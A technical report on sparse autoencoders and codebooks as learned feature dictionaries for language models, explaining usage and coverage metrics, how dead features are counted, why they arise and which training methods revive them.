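# Usage and coverage of learned feature dictionaries in language models

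## What a learned feature dictionary is, and what usage and coverage mean

A learned feature dictionary is a set of vectors that researchers use to describe the internal states of a language model. The model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, and each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, almost none of which means anything to a person. Researchers can describe the same activation with a handful of vectors from the dictionary, which may contain thousands or millions, that add up to roughly the same list. If the dictionary's vectors correspond to recognizable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code, researchers can learn something about what the model is representing at a token by looking at which vectors are used there.

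Usage means what share of a dictionary's features are in use, and how evenly they are used. Coverage means whether the dictionary contains the concepts its builders hoped to find. The two need different measurements, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why people learn dictionaries

A neuron is a unit whose output is one number. Anthropic (2023), the AI company, explained that much of the field had moved away from looking for meaning in single neurons because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

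The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) took as its starting point. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than that space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones when n is large. Nearly perpendicular directions still overlap slightly. If two directions have a cosine of 0.05, a concept present at strength 10 along one registers at 0.5 along the other. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A neuron is one axis of the space, so it responds slightly to many concepts whose directions partly align with it.

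In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained a model on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. The sequences allowed 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. Although each layer of the model had only 128 neurons, some elements of the learned dictionary fired on one particular combination. The elements that tracked whole states identified them with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron at the same recall.

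Researchers now dispute the premise that individual neurons are too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. It estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B (counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows program, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A reply from inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, covered 23 open models and found that bigger models need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. If Cammarata is right, there is less reason to learn a separate dictionary,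 but anyone who uses an existing one still needs to know what it contains.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most dictionaries for language models come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations while the language model itself stays fixed. It has two halves. For an activation x of n numbers and a dictionary of M elements, with M usually much larger than n:

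encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output is a list of M nonnegative strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction dᵢ and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. A feature is one of the M elements (many papers say "latent"), and it fires on a token when its strength on that token is above zero.

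Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the original version, the penalty is the sum of the strengths, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in countless ways, most of them using far more features than necessary.

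A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild it exactly, as does a strength of 5 on the third direction alone. Both have zero reconstruction loss, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favors the single feature aligned with the activation. If the directions could grow freely, a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, instead rescaled every direction to length one after each training step.

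Variants of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for the rest. As Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, pointed out, the penalty also drags down the strengths of features that should be firing.
- TopK keeps the k largest strengths on each token and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty.
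- BatchTopK pools that budget over a batch of tokens, keeping k per token on average, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, with a penalty on the number of features that fire.
- Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction loss: nested portions of the dictionary (say the first thousand features, then the first four thousand) must each rebuild the activation on their own, which pushes broad features to the front. It combines with any of the rules above.

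### Codebooks

A codebook is a dictionary whose elements, called codes, are either used at full strength or not used at all. Tamkin and colleagues' version computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code, then replaces the activation with the unweighted sum of the k most similar codes.

Unlike an SAE feature, a code has no adjustable strength. Suppose a codebook contains the code (3, 4) and selects codes by cosine similarity. The activations (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) all point in the same direction, so the codebook selects this code for all three and reconstructs each as (3, 4), which is exact only for the first. An SAE with the diagonal direction from the earlier example would give them strengths of 5, 10 and 0.5. Codebooks that select by ordinary distance can hold separate codes for different lengths, but this takes more codes per direction. An advantage of codebooks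 is that each code is either on or off, so there are no faint firings to interpret.

Tamkin and colleagues also put their codebooks inside the language model and trained the two together, because early attempts with the model held fixed did much worse. Their dictionary therefore describes a somewhat altered model. In a model with 410 million parameters, adding codebooks with k = 8 to the attention heads lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%.

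### L0 and explained variance

Papers usually describe an SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features that fire per token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that returned x̄ for every token would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning x̄ gives a mean squared error of 200 and the dictionary gives 50, explained variance is 75%. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which would be 25%. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

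Accurate reconstruction with few active features is weak evidence that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature per token, because it could have a separate direction for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

Explained variance is also misleading for ordinary dictionaries, because it weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it. In many models, a few enormous values put nearly all the variation along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that dominant direction. The variance outside it was only about 1/890 of the total, so missing a third of it left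 about 0.04% of the total unexplained. Yet whatever distinguishes one ordinary word from another may well lie outside the dominant direction. McDougall and colleagues, who used both numbers, noted that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

### Usage and coverage

Usage depends on both the dictionary and the sample of text used to measure it. A researcher runs the sample through the model and calculates the share of tokens on which each feature or code fires, called its firing frequency. Utilization is the share of the dictionary that fires at least once on the sample. Elements that never fire on the sample are called dead, though they might fire on other text. Computing these figures doesn't require knowing what any feature means.

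The firing frequencies of all the features in a dictionary add up to L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the number of features. In large dictionaries, the average feature fires rarely. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released TopK dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with widths from about 32,000 to 128,000 features and k set to 50 or 100. At 65,536 features and k = 50, the average feature fires on about one token in 1,300. McDougall and colleagues at Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 suite for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes dictionaries of about a million features, some with an L0 of 10. In those, the average feature fires on about one token in 100,000.

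Both teams measured feature usage in their releases. McDougall and colleagues plotted firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the Qwen Team reported a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public suites and lists the training data of three, including both teams' suites, as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat these counts on the training text, and counts on other text measure something slightly different.

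Coverage is the share of a given set of concepts for which a dictionary has a matching element. Measuring it requires a list of concepts and a rule for what counts as a match. Gao and colleagues, for instance, tested whether any single feature could predict each of 61 yes-or-no properties of text. The Qwen Team uses "feature coverage" differently, to mean the set of features that a benchmark activates, which this report calls usage.

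The list of concepts has to come from outside the dictionary, because training does not settle on one set of features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, stress that the same SAE recipe can recover very different concepts from the same data when only the random starting point changes. Delisle and Tan found that, in five models, between 47% and 63% of the features in one run had a counterpart in another, meaning a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A dictionary graded against its own features would always pass, and so would a dictionary from another run with quite different features.

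A toy example with ten features shows how much usage and coverage can differ. The concepts are ten countries. A feature matches a country if it fires on at least 80% of the tokens that refer to that country and at least 80% of its firings are on those tokens. The researcher checks for matches on text that mentions all ten countries, and measures usage on a separate sample of 1,000 tokens from a guide to French and Italian cheese.

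In dictionary A, nine features respond to punctuation and common words, and the tenth responds to Italy. All ten fire on the cheese guide, but nine of the ten countries have no matching feature. Dictionary B has one good feature for each country, and only those for France and Italy fire on the cheese guide. Dictionary C also has good features for France and Italy, but its other eight never fire on any text.

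| Dictionary and concept list | Utilization on the cheese guide | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A, ten countries | 100% | 10% |
| B, ten countries | 20% | 100% |
| C, ten countries | 20% | 20% |
| C, France and Italy only | 20% | 100% |

Shortening the list raises C's coverage from 20% to 100% without changing the dictionary. B and C have the same utilization on the cheese guide, although eight of B's features would activate on the right text and eight of C's are useless. We can distinguish these cases only by measuring utilization on more text or different text.

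## Dead features: how to tell unused from rarely used

A feature is dead only relative to a sample of text. As the results for dictionaries B and C on the cheese guide showed, a feature that never activates on a sample may be useless, or it may respond to something the sample didn't contain.

### How long researchers wait

Papers differ in the window they use, which is the number of tokens a feature must go without firing before it counts as dead. Templeton and colleagues checked their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries at the end of training with a window of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used the same window, and also applied it during training to decide which features needed reviving. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a window about ten times as long, calling a feature dead if it was active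 on none of 100 million examples. During training they looked for features that had not fired for 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations.

Some windows grow with the dataset instead of spanning a fixed number of tokens. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that each summarize the abstract of a research paper. Its window was the last epoch, or one full pass through the training data. Dead features appeared only in the SAEs with k = 16, and none remained when training ended. The count therefore also depends on when in training it is made. Gao and colleagues saw the number of dead features spike early in training and then generally fall in runs that used their remedies.

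The common software tools leave the choice of window open. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, lists dead features among the quantities the library logs, but gives no window for counting a feature as dead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, records every feature's firing frequency and describes dead features as those that never activate.

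### The chance of missing a live feature

Suppose a feature fires on a randomly drawn token with probability p. It stays silent on that token with probability 1 − p, and on N independent tokens with probability

P(silent) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The product pN is the expected number of firings in the sample.

A live feature that fires on one token in 10 million (p = 10⁻⁷) is expected to fire once in a window of 10 million tokens (N = 10⁷), but there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that it doesn't fire in that window and looks dead. If the feature fires on one token in 100 million, the expected number of firings in the same window is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is 90%.

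| Firing frequency | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A feature that fires on one token in 10 million would fire a million times in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, so features this rare aren't necessarily trivial.

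The same formula gives an upper bound on the frequency of a feature that never fires in a sample of N tokens. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives p = 2.996/N, or about 3/N. A feature with a higher frequency would fire at least once in more than 95% of such samples, so after zero firings, 3/N is the 95% upper bound on the feature's frequency. The bound is about one token in 3.3 million for a sample of 10 million tokens, and one in 33 million for 100 million tokens.

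This bound applies to a single feature chosen in advance. If a million features all fired at a frequency of exactly 3/N, about 50,000 of them would still be silent on the sample. Extending the sample is a better way to find out how many silent features are rare. Suppose 1,000 features are silent on the first 10 million tokens, and 400 of those are still silent after 100 million. Then 600 were rare, and the other 400 are either rarer still or dead.

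No amount of text can bring the bound down to zero, but we can sometimes tell from the encoder's weights that a feature can never fire. A ReLU feature fires when w·x + b is above zero, where w is the feature's row of the encoder matrix, x is the language model's activation, and b is the feature's offset. w·x can't exceed the length of w times the length of x. Suppose w has length 5 and every activation has been rescaled to length 1. Then w·x is at most 5, so a feature with an offset of −6 can't fire on any text. A feature that this test doesn't rule out may still be dead, because the language model may never produce the activations that would trigger it.

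### Why tokens from one document count for less

The formula assumes independent draws, but tokens from the same document tend to share a subject. Suppose a feature responds to the rules of curling, firing on 100 of the 1,000 tokens in one document out of every 100,000, and nowhere else. Its firing frequency is one in a million, so by the formula it has only a 0.005% chance of never firing in 10 million tokens. But if the sample consists of whole documents, 10 million tokens is only 10,000 documents. The expected number of documents about curling is 0.1, and the feature has a 90% chance of looking dead.

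For a sample of whole documents, N should therefore be the number of documents and p the share of documents in which the feature fires at least once. This makes the upper bound much weaker. If the feature never fires in these 10,000 documents, we can conclude only that it probably fires in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 documents.

Researchers can reduce the problem by taking fewer tokens from each of more documents. Bricken and colleagues took 250 activations from each of 40 million stretches of text and shuffled them into a pool of 10 billion. If the shuffling mixed the whole pool, a window of 100 million activations would include only two or three from each stretch on average. Shuffling a small pool helps much less, because it changes the order of the tokens but not the documents they came from. One version of the SAELens code shuffles activations within a buffer, and a programmer noted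 in it that the code should also limit how many tokens come from the same context.

### Cases that strain the definition

*A feature that never activates on one kind of text may activate on another.* Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responds to DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Someone who tested the dictionary only on novels might well count this feature as dead, when it is only unused in novels.

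A mixed corpus only partly solves this. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the same study, so a window of 10 million tokens from that mixture would contain about 13,000 tokens of Arabic. A feature for a subject that comes up once in 10,000 Arabic tokens would fire 1.3 times on average in that window, with a 27% chance of never firing and so looking dead. On 10 million tokens of Arabic it would fire about 1,000 times. A researcher who cares about Arabic or code should run a separate count on that kind of text.

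*A feature may fire only at negligible strength.* A single firing at any strength above zero is enough for a feature to count as alive, but faint firings can be poor evidence of what a feature is for. When Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script fired at a strength above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Faint firings could therefore make this feature count as alive on text that contains no Arabic.

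A threshold above zero would exclude such weak firings, but it needs a sensible scale, such as the length of the activation. If an activation has length 50 and a feature's direction has length 1, a strength of 0.02 contributes a vector only 0.04% as long as the activation, which a researcher could reasonably ignore. A threshold set at some percentage of the feature's own maximum wouldn't work, because any feature that fires at all reaches that maximum at least once.

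The type of SAE also affects what counts as a firing. A ReLU feature fires whenever its value is positive, however small, whereas TopK effectively sets small activations to zero, as Gao and colleagues note. An "above zero" rule is therefore stricter for TopK than for ReLU.

A feature can fire often, and so count as alive by any of these definitions, but still make no sense. Karvonen and colleagues note that features with very high firing frequencies tend to be less interpretable, and that comparisons based on reconstruction and sparsity can miss them. A dictionary could therefore have no dead features but still contain many that nobody can explain.

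### Reading a frequency histogram

A count of dead features records only whether each feature fired, while a histogram of firing frequencies also shows how often features fire. To make the histogram, the researcher takes the base-10 logarithm of each feature's frequency and counts the features in each interval. The logarithm is necessary because frequencies range from perhaps one token in ten to one in ten million, and on a linear scale nearly all the features would fall in the first bar. Dead features need a separate bar because zero has no logarithm.

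The left edge of the chart is unreliable. With 10 million tokens, the lowest nonzero frequency a researcher can observe is 10⁻⁷, or one firing. Among features whose true frequency is exactly 10⁻⁷, about 37% will never fire on the sample, 37% will fire once, 18% twice and 8% more often. Features with the same true frequency therefore end up in different bars, and the 37% that never fire are counted as dead.

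Bricken and colleagues relied on these histograms while developing their method because they had found no single satisfactory measure of quality. Many of the histograms had two humps, which in one dictionary were near 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. They called the left-hand hump the ultralow-density cluster. They informally judged almost all the features in the right-hand hump to be interpretable, and almost none of those in the ultralow-density cluster.

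The researchers concluded that the cluster was probably an artifact of training the SAE and not a property of the language model. Longer training killed more of these features, which supports their conclusion because it suggests that at least some were already dying. In the dictionary they examined most closely, 168 of 4,096 features (4.1%) were dead. Another 292 were in the ultralow group, meaning that they fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers left both groups, which together made up 11.2% of the dictionary, out of their analysis.

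Some rarely used features would have looked dead in a shorter window. If all 292 had a frequency of 10⁻⁷, about 107 of them would not have fired in 10 million tokens, and the dictionary's dead share would have been 6.7%.

A frequency cutoff alone can discard useful features that are rare. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary. In large dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the two humps in the frequency distribution often overlapped. They therefore also used each feature's encoder offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, which measures how closely the two vectors align, to separate the humps.

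Gao and colleagues counted firings over 15 million tokens and did not find this cluster. This may be partly because their training method acted on any feature that had not fired for 10 million tokens, which, as they point out, makes 10⁻⁷ a rough minimum frequency.

### Published dead shares

The best-known figures come from 2024. The window was 10 million tokens for all four dictionaries in the table. The numbers of dead and live features are calculated from the published percentages, which are approximate.

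| Dictionary | Dead share | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1 million | 2% | 21,000 | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4 million | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4, 16 million | 7% | 1.1 million | 14.9 million |

The Claude dictionary with 34 million features was eight times as large as the one with 4 million but had only 4.3 times as many live features. The GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues was half the size of the largest Claude dictionary but had more live features.

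We can't tell from that dictionary's L0 whether the 21.8 million silent features were useless or just rare. If 24 million features each fired on one token in 100 million, about 22 million of them would not fire during the window, and all 24 million together would add only 0.24 to an L0 of up to 300.

Other evidence suggests that training failure was the main cause. With about 2 million features on the small model GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead without any remedies, and that changes to the training method greatly reduced the number. The language model's activations evidently had enough structure to keep most of those features active. Templeton and colleagues also expected better training to reduce their shares of dead features. The 7% figure for GPT-4 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the training procedure worked to revive features that had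 been inactive for 10 million tokens and the evaluation then used the same window.

The 65% figure is a poor estimate for newer dictionaries such as the Qwen Team's, nearly all of which have a negligible number of dead features. Using the same SAE configuration on two models, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) report that almost no features were dead on GPT-2 but over 70% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. A configuration that produces few dead features on one model may therefore produce many on another.

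### What a dead count should state

Dead features can distort other measurements, so their number matters even to people who don't study usage. The first version of SAEBench found that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types. Absorption is a fault in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. When Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of their ReLU SAEs, the new ones had the most absorption of any type. The researchers believe that a high percentage of dead features caused the earlier result.

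A report of dead features should include the corpus, the activation threshold, and the number of tokens and documents, since 10 million tokens could come from 10,000 documents or from a million. A complete statement might read: "Of 65,536 features, 1,311 (2.0%) never activated above zero on 100 million tokens of English web text from 20 million documents." A reader could work out that each silent feature probably fires on fewer than one in 6.7 million documents in a sample of five tokens per document, and that the count provides no evidence about code or Arabic.

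## Why features die and what revives them

A feature that never fires usually stays that way, because training can adjust a feature only through the tokens on which it fires. Researchers train an SAE by gradient descent. For each number in the network, the training program computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number grew. It then moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose feature i has strength fᵢ, decoder direction dᵢ and encoder row wᵢ. The gradients of the reconstruction loss on one token are:

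gradient for dᵢ = −2fᵢ(x − x̂)

gradient for wᵢ = −2[dᵢ·(x − x̂)]x if the feature fires, and 0 otherwise

Both are zero on any token where the feature doesn't fire. This doesn't harm an ordinary feature, because it will get a gradient the next time it fires. A dead feature never fires, so it never gets a gradient, even if using its direction would improve the SAE's poor reconstruction of some activations. It can revive only if other parts of the network change or researchers intervene.

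### Features that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models most features are already dead before the first training step. Most attempts to revive dead features have treated them as a problem that arises during training. The paper traced the contrast between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3, described in the previous section, to the models' activations. In the models with many dead features, a few activation dimensions hold large values that hardly change from token to token.

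Before training, an SAE's biases are zero, so the value that a feature computes before the ReLU, called its pre-activation, is simply w·x. If μ is the average activation, this splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the text. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every token, so it always fires. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10, which its signal is too small to overcome, so it never fires.

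Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the list of each dimension's standard deviation across tokens. If μ is (30, 0, 0, 0) and the standard deviations are 1, 2, 2 and 4, then ‖μ‖ is 30, ‖σ‖ is 5 and γ is 6. When γ is high, the shift usually outweighs the signal, and a feature can then die in two ways:

- A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its shift is so negative that no token lifts its pre-activation above zero.
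- A feature is dead-by-TopK if some tokens do lift it above zero, but at least k other features always rank higher.

The expected share of dead features follows from γ. Encoder rows start as random directions of length 1. In a space of d dimensions, the shifts of such features follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d. Each feature's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), or 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A feature is dead if even this signal can't cancel its shift, which means that the shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels √d and gives

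P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to beat its competitors as well as zero. At high γ, the k features with the largest shifts win on nearly every token. The bar is therefore the shift that only k of the n features exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero:

P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, and the two formulas give these shares:

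| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

The TopK figures already include the features that never get above zero, so adding the two columns would count those features twice. The TopK approximation is close only when γ is above about 3, because at lower values the top k features change from token to token. The 3% figure is therefore rough. As γ grows, the share of dead features approaches 50% for ReLU, since half of all random directions point away from μ, and 1 − k/n, or 99.2%, for TopK.

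Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, where 1 would mean that γ ranked every layer correctly. The predicted percentages were not always accurate. On AlphaFold3, with γ near 15, 98% of features started out dead, as the formula predicts. On ESM3, a protein model with γ near 8 at the layer they studied most, the formula predicts 97%, but the share was 83%. The formula assumes that signals follow a bell curve, and in one ESM3 layer the largest signals typically reached 8 standard deviations, which is enough to activate many features that the formula counts as dead.

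The researchers counted a feature as dead if it never activated on 100,000 held-out tokens. The usual window is 100 times longer, but they found that the share of dead features had leveled off by 100,000 tokens.

Language models fared best in the suite. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features for every one of them, although some SAEs started with many, including one on a layer of ModernBERT where 67.5% of features were dead before training. The models were small, with at most about 410 million parameters, and the dictionaries had only 8,192 features. A low γ may not prevent dead features in a much wider dictionary, since most of the 2 million features in Gao and colleagues' untreated dictionary on GPT-2 were dead.

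### Two speeds of recovery

In principle, training can remove the offset by itself. Many SAEs subtract a learned bias vector b from each activation before encoding it and add b back after decoding. If b reached μ, the shifts would vanish. To see how long this takes, Simon and colleagues generated synthetic activations with a chosen γ and tracked the two kinds of dead feature separately.

At γ = 20, the dead-by-TopK features revived within about 200,000 training steps of 4,096 activations each. Live features receive gradients, and as training reduced their strengths, other features entered the top k. The dead-by-TopK features revived about as fast when the researchers froze the bias. The dead-by-ReLU features revived much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, no dead-by-ReLU features revived.

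The bias is the bottleneck because it moves slowly. At γ = 5 or less, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20, but only 50–70% at γ = 30 or more, where 75–90% of features were still dead. One reason is that the encoder multiplies its weights by the activation, so a tiny change in the weight on a dimension of size 1,000 has a large effect, while the bias has to move the whole distance to μ. The live features therefore learn to reconstruct μ first, which removes most of the error that the bias would have learned from. The bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps when it was trained with every feature frozen, but only 87% after a million steps when the features were trained alongside it.

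Recovery also causes new deaths. As the strengths of live features fall, some drop below zero, and those features become dead-by-ReLU. At γ = 20, these deaths offset about half of the TopK revivals, and at γ = 30 they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead features can therefore stay flat even while many features die and others revive.

Two layers with similar γ can start with the same share of dead features and recover at different rates. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had γ near 15 and began with about 98% of features dead. After the same amount of training, the share had fallen to 83% on ESM3 but was still 98% on AlphaFold3. On AlphaFold3, μ was 160 times as long, so the bias had to move that much farther.

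### Features that die during training

A feature that starts out alive can die during training. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, after removing the offset so that no features were dead at the start. With the strongest of four sparsity penalties, about 80% of the features died.

Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), suggested that features die because they start with random directions, which probably don't help reconstruction. Whenever such a feature fires, training reduces its strength, and the sparsity penalty may stop it from firing altogether before its direction becomes useful.

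The researchers think this also produced the ultralow-density cluster, the group of very rare and mostly meaningless features described in the previous section. Neel Nanda had found a similar cluster, containing more than half of the dictionary, in a replication published alongside Anthropic's original study. The features' encoder rows pointed in almost the same direction, and 95% of the features fired together on one input, but their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic's explanation is that the shared encoder direction acts as an extra negative offset. Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset, so they contribute a nearly constant value after the SAE subtracts its bias. Weights of the opposite sign on those neurons lower a feature's pre-activation on every token.

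If the penalty kills features early, one remedy is to introduce it gradually. By April 2024, Anthropic was starting the penalty at zero and raising it to full strength over the first 5% of training. Less than 1% of features were dead at the end, and the team stopped using revival methods. It had changed several other parts of the training at the same time, so the gradual start may not fully explain the result. Templeton and colleagues' two larger dictionaries, published later that year, still had many dead features.

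High learning rates can also kill features, because an early update may overshoot and leave a feature inactive. Simon and colleagues report inconsistent evidence for this. In their text, they describe more than 90% of features as dead with or without the offset, but in the caption of the same plot, they report less than 6% at every learning rate once the offset is removed.

The training algorithm can also cause deaths. Most researchers use Adam, which bases each update on running averages of past gradients. These averages become outdated while a feature is inactive, and when the feature next fires, the update can be large enough to deactivate it again. A variant called SparseAdam updates the averages only for features that have a gradient. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which SparseAdam substantially reduced such deaths, but they didn't test it themselves.

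### Giving dead features a gradient

*Resampling* turns dead features into new ones partway through training. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out a full procedure:

1. List the features with no firings since the last check.
2. Draw one random activation for each of them.
3. Reconstruct each activation with the current SAE, take the error x − x̂ and rescale it to length 1.
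4. Use the result as the dead feature's decoder direction, set its encoder row to one tenth of the same vector, and set its offset to zero.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the reconstruction is (3, 1) and the bias is zero. The error is (0, 3), so the new direction is (0, 1) and the new encoder row is (0, 0.1). The feature now points in the direction the SAE was missing, and its pre-activation on (3, 4) is 0.4. A ReLU feature would fire here and start receiving gradients, but in a TopK SAE, 0.4 might be too low to make the top k.

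The direction given to a reinitialized feature matters. *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes large improvements in "loss recovered" at each of four resampling points. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. Reinitializing dead features in the ordinary way, without aiming at badly reconstructed activations, did significantly worse in SAEs with about 131,000 features.

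Resampling a dead feature doesn't remove the cause of its death. If the new direction points away from a large μ, the feature may immediately become inactive again. Resampling can also leave in place settings that were learned for the old feature. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigated a type of SAE with learned feature thresholds, after its reconstructions had collapsed on one layer of SmolLM3-3B. Every run that reset the thresholds of resampled features remained stable, while every run that kept the old thresholds became at least partly unstable.

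*Ghost gradients* work continuously instead of at intervals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the method in January, with these steps:

1. Reconstruct the activation as usual and compute the error.
2. Run the features that have been silent for 2 million tokens on their own, replacing the ReLU with the exponential function eᶻ, where z is the pre-activation.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
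4. Compute the squared distance between this output and the error, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential is positive and increasing everywhere, so even a feature with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Because the scaled output is always shorter than the error, training tends to raise the pre-activations of the dead features.

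Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed for training and at first left very few dead features, often none. In February, Anthropic reported that the gains on one-layer models mostly did not appear on larger ones. The team had also found a bug that applied the method to every feature at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so it was unclear what had been helping. By March, after other changes to its training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several earlier techniques, including ghost gradients.

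Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients partly prevented deaths from high sparsity penalties but didn't fix deaths from an offset. They suspect the exponential is the cause, because its slope almost vanishes far below zero. The slope is 0.37 at a pre-activation of −1 but only 0.00005 at −10.

*AuxK* is a simpler auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues. It takes the dead features with the highest pre-activations on a token, typically 512 of them, and asks how well they can reconstruct the main SAE's error e:

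total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead features' reconstruction of e, and α is typically 1/32. The extra term increases training compute by only about 10%, because the encoder has already computed the pre-activations.

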